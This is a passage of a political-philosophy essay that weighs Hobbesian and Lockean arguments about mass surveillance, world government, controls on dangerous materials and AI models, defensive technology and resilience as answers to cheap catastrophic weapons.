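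Huemer argues that as technologies advance, they have larger effects and take less money, time and skill to use, but people can still misuse them. An airliner needs a great deal of energy to carry people quickly, and hijackers can direct the same energy at a building. If this trend continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily. Huemer assumes that people are diverse, not that they are naturally evil, so among 8 billion people at least one will think it a good idea to destroy the species.

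He also calculates what would be lost. If 8 billion people live at any one time, each for 80 years, and humanity lasts another million years, there will be 100 trillion future lives. A one in a million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 million lives.

The argument requires technology to keep advancing until one person can kill everybody, which is far more than equal vulnerability requires. If a new weapon could kill any guarded president but not the whole species, the 100 trillion lives in Huemer's calculation would not be at stake.

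A reader of Huemer's blog suggested that the share of humanity a single attacker can kill might not grow, because people may spread to other planets. Huemer replied that world-destroying technology looks much closer than permanent settlements elsewhere. Another reader doubted that a technology would go overnight from a minor threat to one that could end the species, and expected smaller disasters first, such as the loss of the internet. This objection seems better, because smaller disasters would give governments time to respond before they took away everyone's privacy.

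Several readers proposed better moral education. Huemer answered that culture already teaches people not to murder, which makes murder rare but not rare enough. Sotos's formula for the lifetime of a civilization supports him. If all 8 billion people could destroy the species, humanity would have at least an even chance of lasting a century only if each person's chance of destroying it in a given year were below about one in a trillion.

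But the same arithmetic counts against surveillance. If one person in a million attempted an attack each year, the police would face 8,000 plots a year. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting a century, they could miss only about one plot in a million. No police force has come close to this, so monitoring would probably fail too in the extreme case Huemer describes. Surveillance would have a better chance if far fewer people could attack, or if one success did not kill everyone, but so would less drastic measures.

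### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom proposes a remedy for each kind of danger. For individuals, he proposes preventive policing, which means stopping people while they are still preparing an attack. He illustrates it with an imaginary "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI programs interpret the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police. If this cost $140 per person per year, watching 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, which Bostrom puts at under 1 per cent of world output.

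This remedy depends on whether officers can recognise preparations in time. Bostrom himself notes that this would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the work is and whether it looks different from work that should be allowed. A collection of drones and explosives is fairly easy to recognise, but a scientist growing a dangerous virus may look, on camera, just like a colleague developing a vaccine.

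False alarms would also harm innocent people. Bostrom expects that if easy-to-make nuclear weapons had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In the earlier example of a country with 1,000 plotters, the detection program would produce about that ratio but miss ten plotters. If the government locked up everyone the program flagged, it would imprison 100,000 innocent people, and it might still lose ten cities if each missed plotter could destroy one.

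Bostrom doubts that a government could build such a system in time if it waited until the danger was clear. The system would take years to build, while a blogger might explain a dangerous discovery to the world within days. He therefore suggests that governments could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which somebody might later activate. One safeguard would be to require permission from several independent bodies before the system could operate. He argues that the case for building it grows with the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he does not conclude that governments should build it.

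Bostrom proposes global governance to deal with dangerous states. A world authority could order every state to give up a weapon, send inspectors to check, and perhaps keep some nuclear weapons of its own in case a state cheated. The danger from individuals is another reason for such an authority, which could also make states police their own people. If one person with a pathogen could kill billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens out of respect for their privacy would endanger everyone else, much as a failed state does when it shelters pirates.

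*A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from Hobbes's own theory. It argues that Hobbes valued states only for protecting individuals, so people have reason to replace the system of states if it fails to protect them. Its two examples are Russia's invasion of Ukraine and climate change. It accepts that Hobbes never extended the social contract to states.

Neither example involves the weak threatening the strong. Russia is much stronger than Ukraine, and other governments did not fight for Ukraine partly because doing so risked war with a nuclear power. A world government could have protected Ukraine only if Russia had already submitted to it. The article gives people in weak countries a good reason to want a world government, but Hobbes's argument also needs a reason for the strongest to accept one.

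If small states could kill millions of people in a great power, the great power would have such a reason. But it might prefer to attack them before their weapons were ready, as Israel and the United States did in Iran. The small states would be reluctant to give up the weapons that made them safe, especially to an authority that great powers would probably control. Bostrom notes that both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He adds that a single dominant superpower might be able to prevent devastation without a world government. That superpower would not be a common power in Hobbes's sense, because it would submit to nobody.

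### The limits of punishment

Hobbes's sovereign rules mainly by threat. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes calls civil laws "artificial chains", which are weak in themselves but hold because breaking them is dangerous, not because it is difficult. A thief could easily take an unguarded purse, but he leaves it alone for fear of being hanged.

Punishment deters only if the sovereign can probably find the offender and the offender minds the penalty. If the police catch only one offender in fifty, the penalty has to harm him more than fifty times as much as the crime benefits him. A state can't raise the penalty beyond execution, which means little to someone who expects to die in the attack.

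Even an attacker whom the police can identify may be out of their reach. In *Confronting National Security Threats in the Technology Age*, a 2015 Brookings Institution panel discussion, the Harvard law professor Gabriella Blum described a hacker called OxOmar, who published the credit card details of tens of thousands of Israelis. People generally believe he was a 19-year-old Saudi working from a café in Mexico. Blum said that Israel, Saudi Arabia and Mexico all had some claim to deal with him, and that international law does not clearly settle which should. Stronger policing inside Israel would not have solved this problem, but an agreement between the three governments might have.

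To stop people who do not fear punishment, a government has to make attacks difficult as well as dangerous, and act before they happen. It therefore needs to know far more about what people do in private than Hobbes's sovereign did. Hobbes thought it impossible to make rules for all of people's words and actions, so subjects remained free to decide whatever the law did not cover, such as what they ate and where they lived. AI that watched everyone could make such rules much easier to enforce.

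Hobbes would probably not have objected in principle to a more powerful sovereign. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, he argues that if a sovereign grants his subjects a liberty that leaves him unable to protect them, the grant is void. A right to privacy, or to own a machine that makes DNA, would therefore be void if it made protection impossible. It would be hard to establish that it did, because a ruler who wants to watch his critics has a strong motive to claim this even when it is false.

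Threats of punishment can still work on the people an attacker depends on. A company that sells DNA or rents out computers usually wants to stay in business. One of Huemer's readers suggested making manufacturers liable for what their customers do, arguing that gun makers would then set up excellent background checks overnight. Such a law could stop even an attacker who doesn't fear death, if he needs something from a company that fears bankruptcy.

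### What if the state cannot protect people?

More power will not help a government if the weapon is too cheap, too well hidden or too destructive for anyone to stop. In *The Future of Violence* (2015), Blum and Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the website Lawfare, describe a world in which anyone can use computers, biotechnology or robots to attack anyone from anywhere. They point out that the liberal theory of the state assumes people give up some of their liberty to a body that can protect them, and ask what happens if new technology leaves that Leviathan "toothless".

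In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says subjects must obey their sovereign "as long, and no longer, than the power lasteth" by which he can protect them. After that they may protect themselves, or obey someone else who can. The weapons that seem to call for a more powerful sovereign could therefore end people's duty to obey their current one, if he can't protect them from those weapons.

Whether they would do so depends on how much protection Hobbes requires. William Galston, a political theorist on the Brookings Institution panel, said that no state can guarantee its citizens absolute safety, and Hobbes's observation that people lock their doors even where there are laws suggests he knew this. It seems more reasonable to ask how much safer people are with the state than without it. Suppose a person's yearly risk of a violent death is 0.01 per cent under a government and 1 per cent without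 one, and a new weapon raises these risks to 0.1 and 5 per cent. People are now ten times more likely to die violently under their government, but they have more reason to obey it, because it reduces their risk by 4.9 percentage points instead of 0.99. They would lose this reason if the weapon made them equally likely to die violently with or without a government.

A state may also fail to protect people from one danger while protecting them from the rest. Hobbes holds that nobody can give up the right to protect himself when no one else can protect him, so people would presumably have that right against this one danger. If they used it, they could make things worse. Blum said that after OxOmar's attack, Israeli hackers took revenge on Saudis who had nothing to do with him.

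Others buy protection. Wittes said that he hired a security company after an attack on his website that was too small to interest the police. Galston warned that in parts of Latin America the rich rely on private guards and care less and less about everyone else's safety. This is a serious problem for Hobbes's argument, because the strongest man accepts a common power only if he needs its protection.

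Wittes and Blum still conclude that the state is "the best friend we've got". American University's *Book Review* outlines their proposals, which include more surveillance, rules requiring manufacturers to build in safety features, and liability for faulty software. They compare internet surveillance to the patrols Rome set up when bandits began to use its roads. They think surveillance can increase liberty, because a traveller on a patrolled road gives up some privacy but can go to more places safely.

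Their conclusion assumes that more power can make a state effective again. Galston thought this likely, because states usually catch up with new technology. His example was Egypt, where protesters used Facebook in the 2011 revolution, but the old order was back in control four years later. Blum herself said that states might gain the most from the new technologies. The evidence on AI so far suggests that rich states can keep up more easily than poor ones.

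Poor states that cannot police their own territory would then worry richer ones. The book's summary from its publisher, Perseus Books, calls for more action both to protect such states and to "protect against" them. Blum expected governments to cooperate more, for instance by letting foreign police work on their territory, but she also expected powerful states to carry out more kidnappings and targeted killings abroad. More of these operations would give small states a new reason to arm themselves. They would also put small states under the power of the strong without giving them a judge to appeal to.

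### Polecats and lions

The English philosopher John Locke thought that subjects of an absolute ruler are in a similar position. In section 93 of *Two Treatises of Government*, published in 1689, he mocks the idea that people protect themselves from polecats and foxes, "but are content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions". The polecats and foxes are other subjects, and the lions are absolute rulers.

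Locke argues that people leave the state of nature by setting up a judge to whom everyone can appeal. An absolute ruler's subjects can appeal to the courts against one another, but nobody can judge between them and him, so they remain in the state of nature with the most dangerous person in the country. They are worse off than before, because he has an army and denies them the right to defend themselves. He may keep the peace among them without loving them, just as a farmer stops his working animals from hurting one another.

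History strongly supports Locke, since governments have so far killed far more people than terrorists have. The deadliest terrorist attack, on 11 September 2001, killed about 3,000 people. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, and Mao Zedong's policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions of Chinese.

In response to a similar objection, Huemer acknowledged that governments create a risk of extinction, but argued that it is much smaller than the risk individuals would create. Almost everyone wants the species to survive, so a large group is unlikely to decide to destroy it, whereas among 8 billion people someone will decide to. This is a good answer about extinction but a much weaker one about other disasters, because a dictator can want humanity to survive and still kill millions of people to keep power.

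Suppose that total surveillance cut the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 million people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. It would save an average of 90,000 lives a year. But if it also raised the yearly chance that a government murders 50 million people from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, it would cause an average of 100,000 deaths a year, more than it prevented. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a small change in either risk would reverse the result.

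Surveillance good enough to stop every plot would also free the ruler from fear of his subjects, and that fear may have given him a reason to treat them well. A world government would add to this danger, because people could not flee to another country. Bostrom worries that if the wrong people captured such a government, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

Surveillance can even help the people it is meant to stop. Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union, also on the Brookings Institution panel, pointed out that governments often weaken communication systems to spy on them. Hackers can then use the same weaknesses. If hacking is the danger, a government may have to choose between watching people's computers and securing them.

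Locke accepted strong government, but he wanted the power to make laws placed in a collective body whose members have to obey those laws themselves. Wittes and Blum also think Locke was closer to the truth than Hobbes, because the state can be a threat too, though Blum said she worried less about the American government reading her emails than about her colleagues doing so. Huemer's monitoring of officials and Bostrom's independent bodies follow Locke's idea. Both would work only if the people controlling the AI could not switch off the monitoring of themselves.

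### Controlling materials and AI models

A government can restrict a few dangerous things instead of watching everyone. It can guard enriched uranium, make DNA suppliers check their customers, or require AI companies to limit who can use their most dangerous models. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it. The police would then only have to watch those companies and their customers.

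Huemer doubts that this will keep working. He thinks it has worked so far because few technologies have been able to kill millions, with nuclear weapons the main example. There may be many more in the future, and nobody may know in advance which ones to control. When a reader suggested putting monitoring software in every dangerous device instead of monitoring people, Huemer answered that someone would disable it.

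His first doubt also applies to surveillance. If nobody can foresee how a person might destroy the world, an officer watching him on camera may not recognise what he is doing. General surveillance has the advantage that it may catch a plotter who talks about his aims, even if his method is new. But a quiet plotter with a new method could escape both.

The doubt is also less serious for dangers that people already know about. Controls look most promising for pathogens and less promising for drones and hacking, because people can easily buy drone parts and open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones. Controlling access to AI models therefore mostly delays these dangers.

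### Defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for using that time to build defences in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls his approach "d/acc", where the "d" stands mainly for defensive and "acc" for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack. His examples include better ventilation, quick tests for disease and software with mathematical proofs of its security. He also fears concentrated power, and argues that places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, have often been good for freedom.

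Bostrom had earlier proposed a similar principle, "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people eventually invent every weapon, it helps to invent the defences first. But he warns that this solves nothing in the long run if defence remains much harder than attack.

Huemer expects that. He argues that destroying things is generally easier and cheaper than protecting them. In his Cold War example, the Soviet Union considered building a missile defence, and Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, said that the United States would simply build more missiles, which would cost less than the defence. One reader pointed out that Huemer's own book on anarchism relies on defence being cheaper than attack.

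Neither generalisation holds for every weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of missile defence supports Huemer, but in their model of software flaws, the defender gains the advantage once both sides search thoroughly enough. Huemer also doubts that anyone can foresee every threat, but this matters less for defences that work against a whole class of attacks. Clean indoor air, for example, reduces the spread of airborne diseases, including ones nobody has invented yet.

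Buterin accepts that defences may not always be ready in time. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested that if AI became dangerous very quickly, governments might need to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. That would require an authority with considerable power over companies and states, although this power would cover only one kind of equipment and last for a limited time.

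### Resilience

Resilience means limiting the harm from attacks that succeed and recovering from them quickly. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for it in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few organizations, because such restrictions are hard to enforce and create single points of failure.

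They also think that a model is a poor place to stop misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot detect whether it is for advertising or fraud, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud when the message arrives. They would therefore put most defences where attacks take effect. Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model to defend itself supports part of their case, since strict controls might have denied it that model. Their view is harder to reconcile with how fast AI learned to hack in 2026. They distinguish between what AI can do and how fast people adopt it, but attackers may adopt it faster than hospitals do.

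Wizner also wanted political leaders to admit that some threats will never disappear and do not endanger the country's existence. Cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and he thought the government could cut this to perhaps 2,000 by automatically fining every speeding driver and putting a breath test in every car. Americans accept the deaths because they do not want to live that way. He argued that they should think about terrorism the same way, and that overreaction can do more harm than an attack, as he thought the 2003 invasion of Iraq had.

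This argument works for attacks that a country can survive, but not for the weapon Huemer has in mind, which would leave nobody to recover. The choice between resilience and surveillance therefore depends heavily on how much damage a single successful attack can do.

Suppose that plotters make ten attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people. The average toll is 100,000 deaths a year. If controls on materials, defensive technology and resilience each cut that toll by 80 per cent, and their effects multiplied, it would fall to 800. Surveillance that stopped 99 per cent of the plots, with no other measures, would leave it at 1,000. Three imperfect measures could therefore do slightly better than nearly perfect surveillance, without requiring people to wear cameras.

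If one successful attack would kill everyone, resilience would not help. The yearly risk of extinction would then be about 1 in 250 with controls and defences, 1 in 1,000 with surveillance alone, and 1 in 25,000 with all three. Someone who believed such a weapon was coming would have a strong reason to want surveillance as well, and would have to decide how much danger from a more powerful sovereign to accept in return.
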